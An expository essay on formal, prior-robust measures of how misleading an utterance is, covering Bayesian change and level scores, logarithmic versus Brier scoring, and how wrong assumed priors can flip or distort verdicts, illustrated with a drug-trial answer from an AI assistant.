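# Prior-robust measures of how misleading an utterance is

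## Scoring an utterance by what a Bayesian reader comes to believe

An utterance is misleading when it makes its recipient's beliefs less accurate. False statements often do this, and true ones can too. Kellogg advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast, and it had a study to cite. The US Federal Trade Commission argued that the claim was misleading even though it was not literally false. According to Sobel's (2023) summary of the case in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, half of the children in the study showed no increase in attentiveness and only 10% made significant gains.

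Checking a sentence against the facts will not catch a case like this. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have instead modelled the reader. They give the reader a probability for each way the world might be, work out how a rational reader would revise those probabilities after reading the sentence, and give the sentence a numerical score for how far it moved the reader towards or away from the truth.

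The calculation must start from the reader's prior beliefs. The same true sentence can lead two readers with different priors to change their beliefs in opposite directions. An evaluator who guesses the reader's prior wrongly may get the size of the score wrong, or even its sign. A measure is prior-robust to the extent that its verdict stays the same when that guess changes.

### The drug-trial example

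Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how a drug performed in clinical trials. The trial record could be strong, mixed or weak. Each possibility is a *state*, a complete answer to the question, and exactly one is true. In this example the record is weak, and the assistant replies, "Some trials found a benefit."

That sentence is true in all three states, so its literal content rules none of them out. It still carries information because the reader expects the assistant to use it more often in some states than in others. The *likelihood* of the sentence in a state is the probability the reader assigns to the assistant saying it if that state were true. Suppose the likelihoods are 0.1 for a strong record, 0.6 for a mixed one and 0.3 for a weak one. "Some trials" suits a mixed record well, but an assistant looking at a strong record would usually use a stronger phrase. A reader who works out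 the likelihoods by asking why the assistant chose these words may reach different values from different starting beliefs, but for now the three values are fixed.

The reader's *prior* is the set of probabilities the reader gives to the states before the utterance, and the *posterior* is the set afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior(s) = prior(s) × likelihood(s) / m

Here m is the sum of prior × likelihood over all the states, which is the average likelihood weighted by the prior. It is also the probability the reader assigned in advance to hearing this sentence. For a reader who initially considers the three states equally likely, the calculation is as follows.

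| State | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.6 |
| Weak (true) | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 1 | | m = 0.333 | 1 |

The posterior matches the likelihoods only because the prior is even and these likelihoods happen to add up to 1. The reader's probability for the truth falls from 33% to 30%, and the probability of a mixed record nearly doubles. With other priors, the same sentence raises the probability of a weak record.

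### Skyrms's test and the shell game

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed an influential test: a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the state in which the sender sends it, or raises the probability of any other state. Skyrms wanted a theory that would cover fireflies and bacteria as well as people, so the test doesn't refer to intentions or outright belief. He counts a misleading signal as deceptive only if the sender sends it systematically and gains from it at the receiver's expense. By this test, the assistant's sentence misleads the even-handed reader in both ways, because it lowers the probability of the true state and raises the probability of a false one.

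Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, reject the second half of the test, arguing that a rise in the probability of a false state is not enough to mislead anyone. In their counterexample, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and lets you turn one over. You turn over the third cup and find it empty, so your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the other two cups is also empty, and your probability that the ball is under it has gone up. Skyrms's test therefore counts you as misled, even though you have only learned that the ball is not under the third cup.

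The test also gives odd results for sequences of signals. Suppose there are three states and the first is true. The test counts a move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) as misleading because the probability of the second state rises, and a further move to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) as misleading because the probability of the third rises. Yet together the two moves raise the probability of the true state and lower the probability of both false ones, which is clearly an improvement.

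Fallis and Lewis therefore say that a signal is misleading if and only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. With two states, this leaves little room for dispute, since the true state can lose probability only to the one false state. With three or more states, whether a signal counts as misleading can depend on how accuracy is measured, and they decline to choose a measure. They even leave open whether lowering the probability of the true state always misleads, since the same signal may also lower the probability of a false state. They note that under the logarithmic measure, a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state.

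Under the new definition, some signals that exploit the receiver don't count as misleading. Fallis and Lewis accept this drawback and call such signals sneaky. For example, female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the males have adjusted to the mimicry, the flash only rules out the possibility that no firefly is there. Davis gives a numerical example of a similar case in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* Before the flash, the male gives probability 1/3 to a mate, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. Afterwards, he gives 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. If a predator is there, the flash has doubled the probability he gives to the truth, even though responding to it gets him eaten.

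Fallis and Lewis assume in their examples that all states are initially equally probable. They do this for simplicity and say that the framework does not require it. But the assumption matters more than this suggests, because some accuracy measures that behave well on an even prior behave strangely on an uneven one.

### The change score

The *change score* of an utterance is how much less accurate it made the reader. In bits, it is

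change score = log2( prior of the true state / posterior of the true state )

A positive score means that the utterance misled the reader, and a negative score means that it informed the reader. A score of one bit means that the utterance halved the probability the reader assigns to the truth.

Bayes' rule turns this into a more useful form. Write l* for the likelihood of the sentence in the true state. The posterior of the true state is its prior times l* / m. Dividing the prior by that posterior cancels the prior of the true state, which leaves

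change score = log2( m / l* )

In the drug example this is log2(0.333 / 0.3), or about 0.15 bits. The sentence misleads the reader when m is larger than l*, that is, when the reader gave the sentence a higher probability than someone who knew the truth would have. Because m is an average that includes l*, this happens exactly when the sentence is more likely on average under the false states, weighted by the reader's prior, than under the true state. The prior enters the formula only through m, so an evaluator's mistakes about the prior can distort the score only by changing m.

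Clarkson, Myers and Schneider had proved the equivalent result for computer security in *Belief in Information Flow*, which measures how much a program's output reveals to an attacker who may start with mistaken beliefs about a secret. They define the flow of information as the attacker's inaccuracy before the output minus the inaccuracy after it, which is the change score with its sign reversed. By their Theorem 2, the flow equals the surprise of the output under the attacker's initial beliefs minus its surprise given the real secret, or log2(l* / m) in the notation used here.

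In their password example, an attacker is 98% sure that a password is A and gives 1% each to B and C. The password is C. The attacker tries A and the program rejects it. The attacker gave rejection a probability of 0.02, but it was certain given the real password, so the change score is log2(0.02 / 1), about −5.64 bits. This is a large gain in accuracy, but the attacker now gives 50% each to B and C, so a measure of certainty would count it as a loss. In another of their examples, a program reports a secret bit correctly 99% of the time, and an attacker with no prior opinion sees a wrong report. Accuracy falls by 5.64 bits, a negative flow that Clarkson and colleagues call "misinformation", but a measure of certainty would count a gain of 0.92 bits.

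They also prove that flows add up over a series of observations if the posterior from each becomes the prior for the next. The same holds for change scores. An evaluator can score a long answer sentence by sentence and sum the results, as long as the likelihood of each sentence accounts for the earlier ones.

### Why logarithms

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting probabilities other than the ones they hold. The most popular of several proper rules is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all the states. In *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, McCutcheon bases his case for the logarithmic rule on a 1966 theorem by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. By this theorem, when there are more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is, apart from a constant multiple, the only proper rule that depends smoothly on the probability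 of the actual outcome and on nothing else. McCutcheon removes the smoothness condition.

McCutcheon argues that it is right to ignore how a reader spreads probability over the false states, using an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70% but disagree about how likely the die is to show a six. When the coin lands heads, the Brier score rates Amy as less accurate than Beatrice only because they disagree about a die that nobody rolled.

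A commenter on Davis's essay gives a contrasting case. A seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses want to help, and the other third want to hinder and will name the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, so the seeker heads in the worst possible direction. But the probability for north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, so the change score is −0.42 bits and the lie counts as informative. The Brier score (higher is worse) rises from 0.75 to 0.89, which correctly counts the lie as misleading.

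The Brier score gets other cases wrong when the prior is uneven. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, consider a physicist at the time of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which tested whether the Earth moves through a stationary ether. The physicist gives 4% to the truth, that there is no ether, and 48% each to a stationary ether and to an ether that the Earth drags along. The experiment eliminates the stationary ether. The probability of the truth nearly doubles, to about 8%, yet the Brier score worsens from 1.38 to 1.69 because the probability of the false dragged-ether theory rises to 92%. On the change score, the physicist gains 0.94 bits. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a simple logarithmic score avoids such counterexamples, but they object that it cannot support the usual accuracy-based proof that beliefs ought to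 obey the laws of probability. That objection doesn't matter here, because a simulated Bayesian reader obeys those laws by construction.

By the identity, if a sentence is equally likely in every state it leaves open and impossible in the rest, then m cannot exceed l*, whatever the prior, so it is never misleading under the logarithmic score. An evaluator who cares about what readers do next will still want to look at the false states separately, as the seeker's case shows.

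Critics of the logarithm also object that it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put zero probability on the truth. McCutcheon replies that the penalty grows slowly before that point, reaching only about 40 bits for an event given one chance in a trillion. When scoring utterances, a zero likelihood can make the penalty infinite. If the evaluator assumes that the assistant would *never* say "Some trials found a benefit" about a weak record, then l* is zero and the score is infinite. Small likelihoods need care for the same reason.

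### The level score, and other baselines

The *level score* is how inaccurate the reader is after the utterance, whatever the reader believed before:

level score = log2( 1 / posterior of the true state )

The level score for the even-handed reader of the drug answer is log2(1 / 0.3), or about 1.74 bits. The reader's inaccuracy before the assistant spoke was 1.58 bits, and the sentence added 0.15 (the figures are rounded). In general, the level score is the reader's inaccuracy beforehand plus the change score.

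Two utterances can have the same level score even when one moves the reader toward the truth and the other moves the reader away from it. The attacker who wrongly trusted password A ended with probability 1/2 on the truth, after a gain of 5.64 bits. In another case that Clarkson and colleagues work through, an attacker is 99% sure of the correct value of a secret bit, sees a wrong report, and also ends at 1/2, after a loss of 0.99 bits. Both have a level score of 1 bit. The change score is the better guide to what the utterance did, and the level score is the better guide to whether the reader is now adequately informed. An empty reply has a change score of zero, even if the reader remains badly informed.

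Sobel uses another baseline, the beliefs that other available messages would have induced. In the logarithmic version of his definition, a message is deceptive if another available message would have led the reader to assign a higher probability to the true state. The assistant's sentence is therefore deceptive for any reader who would have assigned a higher probability to a weak record after reading "Most trials found no benefit", even if the actual sentence moved that reader towards the truth. This test is stricter, and it requires the evaluator to specify what else the speaker could have said.

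### Why some truths must mislead

The philosopher Pruss (2021), in *Misleadingness simpliciter*, argues that even a good measure of accuracy can count learning a truth as a loss. Suppose a billion people have taken a highly beneficial medication, and about two hundred thousand of them will die of various causes in any given week. A researcher samples a hundred thousand of these people at random and learns that half of the sample died within a week of taking the drug, which is true but a very unlikely coincidence. The researcher rationally concludes that the drug is deadly, and is surely worse off for having learned this truth. Pruss defines a proposition as misleading when updating on it lowers the overall accuracy of one's beliefs. He thinks he can prove that a true proposition can be misleading under any measure that sums a single strictly proper score over all propositions. A score is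 strictly proper when only one's real probabilities achieve the best expected score.

Schwarz, in *Decreasing accuracy through learning*, points out that updating on a truth can never worsen the logarithmic score if one scores only the probability of the actual world, described in full detail. The drug example shows how this is compatible with a positive change score. If the world is described in enough detail to include the assistant's reply, the true description is "the record is weak and the assistant says that some trials found a benefit". The even-handed reader gave this a probability of 0.1 before the reply and gives it 0.3 afterwards, a gain of 1.58 bits. But nearly all of what the reader learned was what the assistant would say. On the question the reader asked, whether the record is strong, mixed or weak, there was a loss of 0.15 bits. True evidence can be misleading under any score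 for a question coarser than the whole world, so the states should be fixed before anything is scored.

A lie can also make a listener's beliefs more accurate. In a 2025 post on lying, Pruss imagines a speaker who thinks it 50% likely that there was once life on Mars, and a listener who thinks it 40% likely. By inventing an experiment that favours past life, the speaker can move the listener towards a view the speaker considers more accurate. If there was life on Mars, the change score on that question is negative even though the statement is a lie, because the score measures the statement's effect on belief and not the speaker's honesty.

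Under any strictly proper score, readers still expect, by their own probabilities, to gain from evidence that bears on the question. Before the assistant answers, for example, the even-handed reader expects to gain about 0.14 bits from finding out whether it will use the sentence or say something else.

*A feature of logarithmic scoring rule* (Pruss, 2024) shows that the logarithmic score also satisfies a stronger condition. The expected gain is positive even given the true state, so an evaluator who knows the truth can expect evidence to help every reader who has the right likelihoods, whatever that reader's prior. *Very open-minded scoring rules* (Pruss, 2024) gives the exact condition. Evidence helps on average, given the truth, whenever x·T(x) is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards, where T(x) is the score for giving the truth probability x. To prove this, note that the chance of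 a piece of evidence given the truth is its overall chance times the posterior of the truth, divided by the prior of the truth. After substituting this, it remains to show that the average of x·T(x) over the possible posteriors is at least as large as its value at the prior, which convexity guarantees.

For the logarithmic score, x·log x is convex everywhere. For the Brier score on a single yes-or-no question, the corresponding function is convex only up to x = 2/3, so when readers are already fairly confident of the truth, hearing more can lower their expected score.

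The reader's average gain can be small. Given a weak record, the assistant says "Some trials found a benefit" with probability 0.3, and the even-handed reader loses 0.152 bits. With probability 0.7 it says something else, and the reader gains 0.070 bits. The average gain is less than 0.004 bits. All of this assumes that the reader's likelihoods match the speaker's habits. If the assistant uses the sentence for weak records more than 32% of the time while the reader still assumes 30%, the reader loses on average. Pruss (2026), in *More on strong open-mindedness*, distinguishes this danger from bad luck in the evidence. His example is a public that wrongly distrusts Dr. Smith and tends to believe the opposite of whatever her experiments reveal, so that her results lead people away from the truth on average, through no fault of hers.

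## How verdicts change when the assumed prior is wrong

An evaluator who has every likelihood right can still get the change score, log2(m / l*), wrong by assuming the wrong prior, which gives the wrong m. This error can reverse the score's sign, so that a helpful sentence counts as misleading. It can also distort the score's size without changing its sign, or put readers or utterances in the wrong order, which matters when choosing the less misleading of two answers.

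### Errors of sign

Two readers see the assistant's answer, "Some trials found a benefit." Reader A doubts the drug, and reader B is optimistic about it. They agree that the assistant would give this answer with probability 0.1 if the record were strong, 0.6 if it were mixed, and 0.3 if it were weak. The record is actually weak.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (strong, mixed, weak) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
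| m | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Posterior (strong, mixed, weak) | 0.05, 0.63, 0.32 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| Change score | +0.34 bits | −0.32 bits |

The sentence is evidence against a strong record and for a mixed one. Reader B had put most of the probability on a strong record, and the sentence shifts some of that probability to the truth. Reader A had put little probability on a strong record, so the main effect is to make a mixed record look more likely than a weak one.

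The dividing line between such readers is easy to find. Write s, x and w for the prior probabilities of a strong, mixed and weak record. The sentence misleads when m is greater than l*, which here means

0.1s + 0.6x + 0.3w > 0.3

Because the three priors add up to 1, the right-hand side equals 0.3s + 0.3x + 0.3w. The terms in w cancel, leaving 0.3x > 0.2s. The sentence therefore misleads any reader who thinks a mixed record is more than two thirds as probable as a strong one. This includes reader A, who thinks a mixed record is twice as probable, but not reader B, who thinks it is a third as probable.

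The prior probability of the truth has dropped out of this condition. In general,

m / l* = p + (1 − p) × R

where p is the reader's prior for the true state. R is the average likelihood of the sentence in the false states, weighted by how probable the reader thinks each of them, divided by its likelihood in the true state. The sign of the score depends only on whether R is above or below 1. An evaluator who finds out how many people already suspect that the record is weak has therefore learned nothing about the sign. Someone who gives 0.4 to a weak record, as reader A does, but 0.45 to a strong one and 0.15 to a mixed one, gains 0.23 bits from the sentence that costs reader A 0.34.

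With only two states, there is a single false state, so R is a ratio of likelihoods and the prior cannot change the sign. But a question with two answers may involve other unknowns. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes an unfinished chess game that Smith and Jones have left in a faculty lounge. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is ahead. Alice believes that Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob believes that Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

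Suppose, for example, that white gets ahead 80% of the time when the stronger player has white and 20% otherwise. Alice and Bob both start at 50% on who is stronger, but Alice is 90% sure that Smith has white and Bob is 90% sure that Smith has black. When they learn that white is ahead, Alice's probability that Smith is stronger rises to 74% and Bob's falls to 26%. If Smith is stronger, Alice gains 0.57 bits from the true remark "White is ahead" and Bob loses 0.94. An evaluator who had asked them only who was stronger would have recorded the same prior for both.

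To work out when this can happen, Jern and colleagues draw each situation as a network of up to three variables, with arrows running from causes to effects, and let two people differ only in their priors for variables that have no causes in the network. Their beliefs in the hypothesis can move in opposite directions only if one of those variables can affect the evidence by a route that doesn't pass through the hypothesis. Who has the white pieces is one such variable.

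Jern and colleagues use the result to reinterpret a well-known 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't, and ended up disagreeing more than before. Lord and his colleagues attributed this to biased processing. Jern and colleagues show that unbiased updating would also produce the split if participants expected researchers to find what those researchers already believed, and thought that most experts disagreed with their own view. A supporter would then discount the unfavourable study as what such researchers would report anyway, and be more impressed by the favourable one. The participants could therefore have been reasoning correctly, but the analysis doesn't show that they were.

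Whether the unknown prior matters can also depend on which question the evaluator scores. In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2025) considers two people who are unsure whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. The first assigns probability 3/8 to liberal policies being best on both issues, 1/8 to conservative policies being best on both, and 1/4 to each split combination. The second swaps the 3/8 and the 1/8. Both then learn only that the same side is right on both issues. On each issue, the first person's probability for the liberal policy rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and the second person's falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

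Suppose the liberal policy is best on both issues. If we score the message on the economy alone, it informs the first person by 0.26 bits and misleads the second by 0.58 bits. If we score it on the pair of issues, it informs each of them by one bit, because each had given a total probability of 1/2 to the two combinations it leaves open. The evaluator therefore needs to know the person's prior to tell whether the message informs or misleads them about the economy, but not to tell whether it does so about the pair.

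More information won't necessarily bring such readers together. Danenberg proves that the divergence on every issue can persist through an infinite series of signals. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a similar result from models by Freeborn, in which agents split into factions because of their priors, even though they agree about how reliable the evidence is.

Two readers can get change scores of opposite sign even when the states lie along a single scale, because the score depends on the probability of one state, which can rise for one reader and fall for the other. This happens to readers A and B, whose states are strong, mixed and weak. An earlier theorem by Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, which Danenberg builds on, doesn't rule this out, because it concerns beliefs as a whole. It shows that when a finite set of states lies along a single scale, no shared signal can push one Bayesian's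 overall beliefs towards the low end and another's, which were already higher, further towards the high end.

### Errors of size

Even when assuming the wrong prior doesn't change the sign of the result, it can greatly change the size. After a wrong report from the 99%-reliable program that Clarkson and colleagues call FLIP, a reader with an even prior lost 5.64 bits, while a reader already 99% sure of the truth lost only 0.99. For both readers l* is 0.01, but the first had given that report a probability of 0.5 and the second only 0.0198. By the same formula, a reader who was 99% sure of the wrong value loses 6.6 bits.

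With two states, the likelihoods determine R, which is 99 for this output. As the reader's prior for the truth falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, the loss rises from almost nothing to log2(99), or 6.63 bits. An evaluator who assumes an even prior when the audience is confident and right will overstate the harm nearly sixfold.

The value of a correct output varies just as widely. One from FLIP is worth 0.01 bits to the reader who was 99% sure of the truth, 0.99 bits to the even-handed reader and 5.64 bits to the reader who was 99% sure of the wrong value. Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, finds a similar effect in decision-making. He uses the true probabilities to calculate the average payoff of a person who acts on possibly mistaken beliefs. A signal can be worth more to such a person than to someone with accurate beliefs, because it may correct a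 mistaken prior. It can also have negative value if the person misreads it badly enough.

An evaluator who doesn't know what readers believe may use the real frequencies as the prior, such as the share of drugs whose trial records are weak. That is a well-informed reader's prior, so using it will tend to understate the value of correcting a badly informed reader.

### Errors of ranking

How much an utterance misleads a reader depends on the measure as well as the prior. In the FLIP example, the reader who was 99% sure of the truth falls to 50%, and the even-handed reader falls from 50% to 1%. Both lose 49 percentage points, but the even-handed reader loses almost six times as many bits.

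The orderings can reverse. Suppose there are two states, and the sentence is three times as likely in the false state as in the true one. Three readers start with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the true state.

| Prior for the truth | Posterior | Drop in probability | Loss in bits | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
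| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 1.49 | 0.240 |

The reader who started at 0.5 has the largest drop in probability and the largest rise in the Brier score. The reader who started at 0.1, and was already mostly wrong, has the largest loss in bits but the smallest drop in probability, because that probability could fall by at most 0.1. An evaluator looking for the audience that a sentence harms most would therefore choose differently depending on the measure.

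Philosophers of science have met the same problem in measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties* (Roche, 2014) corrects Festa's classification of how various measures behave when the prior varies but the ratio of posterior to prior stays fixed. Any measure that depends only on that ratio, such as the change score, stays fixed too. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 are both changes of one bit. The plain difference is forty times larger for the first fall. The likelihood ratio is also larger for the first, since halving a probability of 0.8 takes evidence of six to one against the truth, while halving a probability of 0.02 takes only about two to one. Each measure holds a different quantity constant, and an evaluator has to decide which quantity matters before comparing readers.

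*Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2014) argues for the likelihood ratio because priors are always somewhat uncertain. If a measure is much more sensitive to small changes in some priors than in others, slightly misjudging a prior can reverse a comparison between two hypotheses. The paper therefore requires that small errors of equal size shift the result equally, whatever the prior. It measures an error's size relative to x(1 − x), where x is the prior, so a five-point shift is modest at 50% and very large near zero. Given some background assumptions, only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio meets this requirement. For all three readers in the table, it gives 1.58 bits towards the false state.

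According to the paper, this rules out the other candidates but does not prove that the likelihood ratio is the true measure of support. The likelihood ratio also has a problem when several states are false. The likelihood of the assistant's sentence given "not weak" is an average over strong and mixed records, so it depends on the reader's prior. The likelihood ratio for "weak" against "not weak" is 0.69 for reader A and 1.33 for reader B, so the two readers again disagree about whether the sentence counts for or against "weak".

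Rankings of utterances depend just as much on the assumed prior. Suppose the assistant could instead have said, "The best trial found a large benefit", with likelihoods of 0.3 for a strong record, 0.2 for a mixed one and 0.2 for a weak one. Reader A would lose 0.14 bits from this sentence and 0.34 from the original. Reader B would lose 0.38 bits from it but gain 0.32 from the original. An evaluator who assumes an even prior calculates a loss of 0.15 bits for the original and 0.22 for the alternative. The evaluator therefore prefers the original, which is the right choice for reader B but the wrong one for reader A.

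The level score introduces its own ranking error because it leaves out where the reader started. The original sentence raised reader A's inaccuracy from 1.32 bits to 1.66 and lowered reader B's from 2.32 bits to 2. The level score includes only the final values, so an evaluator who treats it as a verdict on the assistant will conclude that the sentence served reader B worse, and will blame the assistant for an error reader B already had.

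### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

When evaluators know nothing about the audience, they often give every state the same probability, as Fallis and Lewis do in their examples. This still involves an assumption, because the probabilities depend on what the evaluator has listed as a state.

Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives a simple example of how changing only the vocabulary can change the probability an even prior assigns. If you can say only whether an object is colourful, an even prior makes the probability that it is colourful 1/2. Now suppose that "colourful" means red, blue or green, and that you describe the object by saying whether each of those three words applies. Seven of the eight possible combinations make the object colourful, so an even prior over the combinations gives 7/8.

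The drug example is no more stable. An evaluator might reasonably split strong records into those where every trial found a benefit and those where most did, or might instead split the mixed or the weak records in a similar way. Suppose the sentence is equally likely on both sides of the split, and the evaluator gives equal probability to each of the four resulting states.

| States listed | Implied prior (strong, mixed, weak) | Change score |
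|---|---|---|
| The original three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +0.15 bits |
| Strong divided in two | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | −0.13 bits |
| Mixed divided in two | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | +0.42 bits |
| Weak divided in two | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | +0.12 bits |

Dividing the strong records changes the verdict on a sentence from misleading to informative, even though it changes neither what the assistant said nor what any reader believes.

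Halpern and Koller show that if a rule of inference gives the same answer however the states are described, then from information that isn't itself about probabilities it can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows by logic. It can't even presume that two unrelated propositions are independent. They propose requiring the same answers only under changes of description that are appropriate to the subject. For example, it may be appropriate to replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not to replace "red" with "sparrow". An evaluator's list of states is therefore a substantive assumption and needs a defence like any other.

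Asking real people for their priors doesn't entirely avoid the problem. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's stated probabilities lean towards an even spread over whatever events the questioner lists, and suggests that people start by giving each listed event an equal share. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman report mostly replicating a related 2003 finding by Fox and Rottenstreich, in which small changes of wording suggested different ways of dividing the possibilities. The effects were weaker, though, and some scenarios did not consistently support the finding. A survey that lists two kinds of strong record may therefore find readers who look more like reader B than a survey that lists one would.

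### The case for a single prior

Using a single prior is still reasonable in principle. An utterance affects the people who receive it, so an evaluator who knows what they believe should use that knowledge. A note to cardiologists isn't misleading just because someone who had never heard of the drug would misunderstand it. Testing the note against every conceivable prior would ignore what the evaluator knows about its readers and judge it partly by beliefs that none of them hold.

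US consumer law takes a similar approach. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC (the regulator in the Kellogg case) treats a practice as deceptive only if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. When a seller targets a specific audience, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that group. This standard specifies whose beliefs count, but the evaluator still has to find out what those beliefs are.

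The defence is strongest when the members of the audience resemble one another. Suppose half the readers are like A and half like B. Their average prior is 0.4 for a strong record, 0.3 for a mixed one and 0.3 for a weak one, though no reader has that prior. The sentence scores a nearly harmless +0.05 bits on it, while half the readers lose a third of a bit and the other half gain about as much. Averaging the two scores gives +0.01 bits, which also hides this split. With fixed likelihoods, the score of the average prior is never lower than the average of the scores, because m is an average over the prior and the logarithm curves downwards. Scoring an utterance for a single "typical" reader therefore tends to make it look somewhat worse for a mixed audience than it is on average, while hiding the readers it misleads most.

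The estimate also has to be precise enough to support the verdict. For reader A, the sign changes only if an evaluator moves 16 percentage points of probability from a mixed record to a strong one, and a decent survey could rule out an error that large. For the even-handed reader, about 7 points is enough. The survey would need separate questions about the false states, since the sign depends on the balance between strong and mixed.

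A company writing to its long-standing customers may be able to meet these conditions, but they are harder to meet for an AI assistant that gives the same answer to patients, doctors and investors. Measures that score AI dialogue using one simulated reader have the same difficulty.

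## Likelihood ratios and the direction of a reader's update

An evaluator who doesn't know the audience's priors can sometimes still tell which way a sentence will shift the audience's beliefs. For a question with two possible answers and no other unknowns, the likelihoods alone determine the direction. For other questions, they determine it only under a strict condition, which an evaluator can check without consulting readers.

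### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Take a hypothesis H and its denial, not-H. Bayes' rule gives the posterior of each as its prior times its likelihood, divided by m. Dividing one posterior by the other cancels m and leaves

posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × (likelihood given H / likelihood given not-H)

The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability of not-H, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. When a reader updates on an utterance, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds of H by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the utterance if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If this ratio is below 1, H becomes less probable for every reader who was not already certain that H was true or false.

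The three readers who gave the truth probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lost between 0.26 and 1.49 bits when they heard a sentence three times as likely in the false state as in the true one. But the sentence divided each reader's odds on the truth by the same factor of three, from 9 to 3, from 1 to 1/3 and from 1/9 to 1/27.

Alan Turing used this factor in 1941 to break German ciphers at Bletchley Park, where he worked with the statistician I. J. Good. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good calls its logarithm the weight of evidence in favour of H. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the rule becomes "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Turing called the base-10 unit a ban, after the town of Banbury, which supplied the codebreakers' stationery. A tenth of a ban, or deciban, multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good thought this was about the smallest weight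 of evidence that people can perceive. *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* traces the ratio itself back to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777.

Good derives the measure from two assumptions. The first is that the weight of a piece of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if false. The second is that the posterior should depend only on that weight and the prior. The weight must therefore increase with the likelihood ratio. If the weights of successive pieces of evidence must also add up, the weight has to be the logarithm of the ratio, apart from the choice of unit.

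One of his examples is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded, since 1/3 is twice 1/6. Any other number multiplies them by 4/5. The weights are about 3 decibans and −1 deciban, so someone watching the rolls can keep a running total without first deciding how likely the die is to be loaded.

In 1965, the philosopher Ian Hacking stated the *law of likelihood*, which does not use priors. It holds that evidence supports one hypothesis over another if the evidence is more probable under the first, and that the likelihood ratio measures how strong that support is. The statistician Richard Royall later built a general approach to statistics on this law, and people who measure support by likelihoods alone are called likelihoodists. Not all statisticians agree with them, and according to *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*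 (2024), analysts still measure and interpret evidence in different ways.

Royall applied the law of likelihood to a patient who tests positive for a rare disease. The patient may still be very unlikely to have it, but Royall wrote that treating the result as evidence *against* the disease would be "simply and unequivocally wrong". The blog post *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) objects that his only reason is that this would violate the law. In this case the odds form of Bayes' theorem gives another reason, because a positive result raises the probability of disease for every patient who was uncertain, even if that probability remains low.

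### Hypotheses that cover several states

Most hypotheses that readers care about are true in more than one state. Suppose a patient wants to know whether a drug works and reads the true sentence, "The company stopped the trial early." Companies stop some trials because the drug is doing so well that it would be wrong to withhold it from the comparison group, and others because the drug is plainly failing. Two readers might disagree about which reason is more common.

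| State | Reader C's prior | Reader D's prior | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| t: works, stopped early | 0.1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| t′: works, ran to the end | 0.4 | 0.1 | No |
| f: doesn't work, stopped early | 0.4 | 0.1 | Yes |
| f′: doesn't work, ran to the end | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |

T is the hypothesis that the drug works, which covers t and t′, and F is the hypothesis that it doesn't, which covers f and f′. Both readers start with a probability of 0.5 for T. They take the sentence literally, so they rule out t′ and f′. Reader C is left with 0.1 on t and 0.4 on f, so C's probability for T falls to 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. Reader D's probability for T rises to 0.8.

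The odds form still holds, but the likelihood of the sentence given T is now an average:

likelihood given T = sum over T of (prior × likelihood) / sum over T of prior

For reader C this is (0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) / 0.5, or 0.2, and the likelihood given F is 0.8, so the ratio is 1/4. For reader D the ratio is 4. The two readers agree on the likelihood of the sentence in each of the four states, but their likelihood ratios favor opposite answers to the question they care about.

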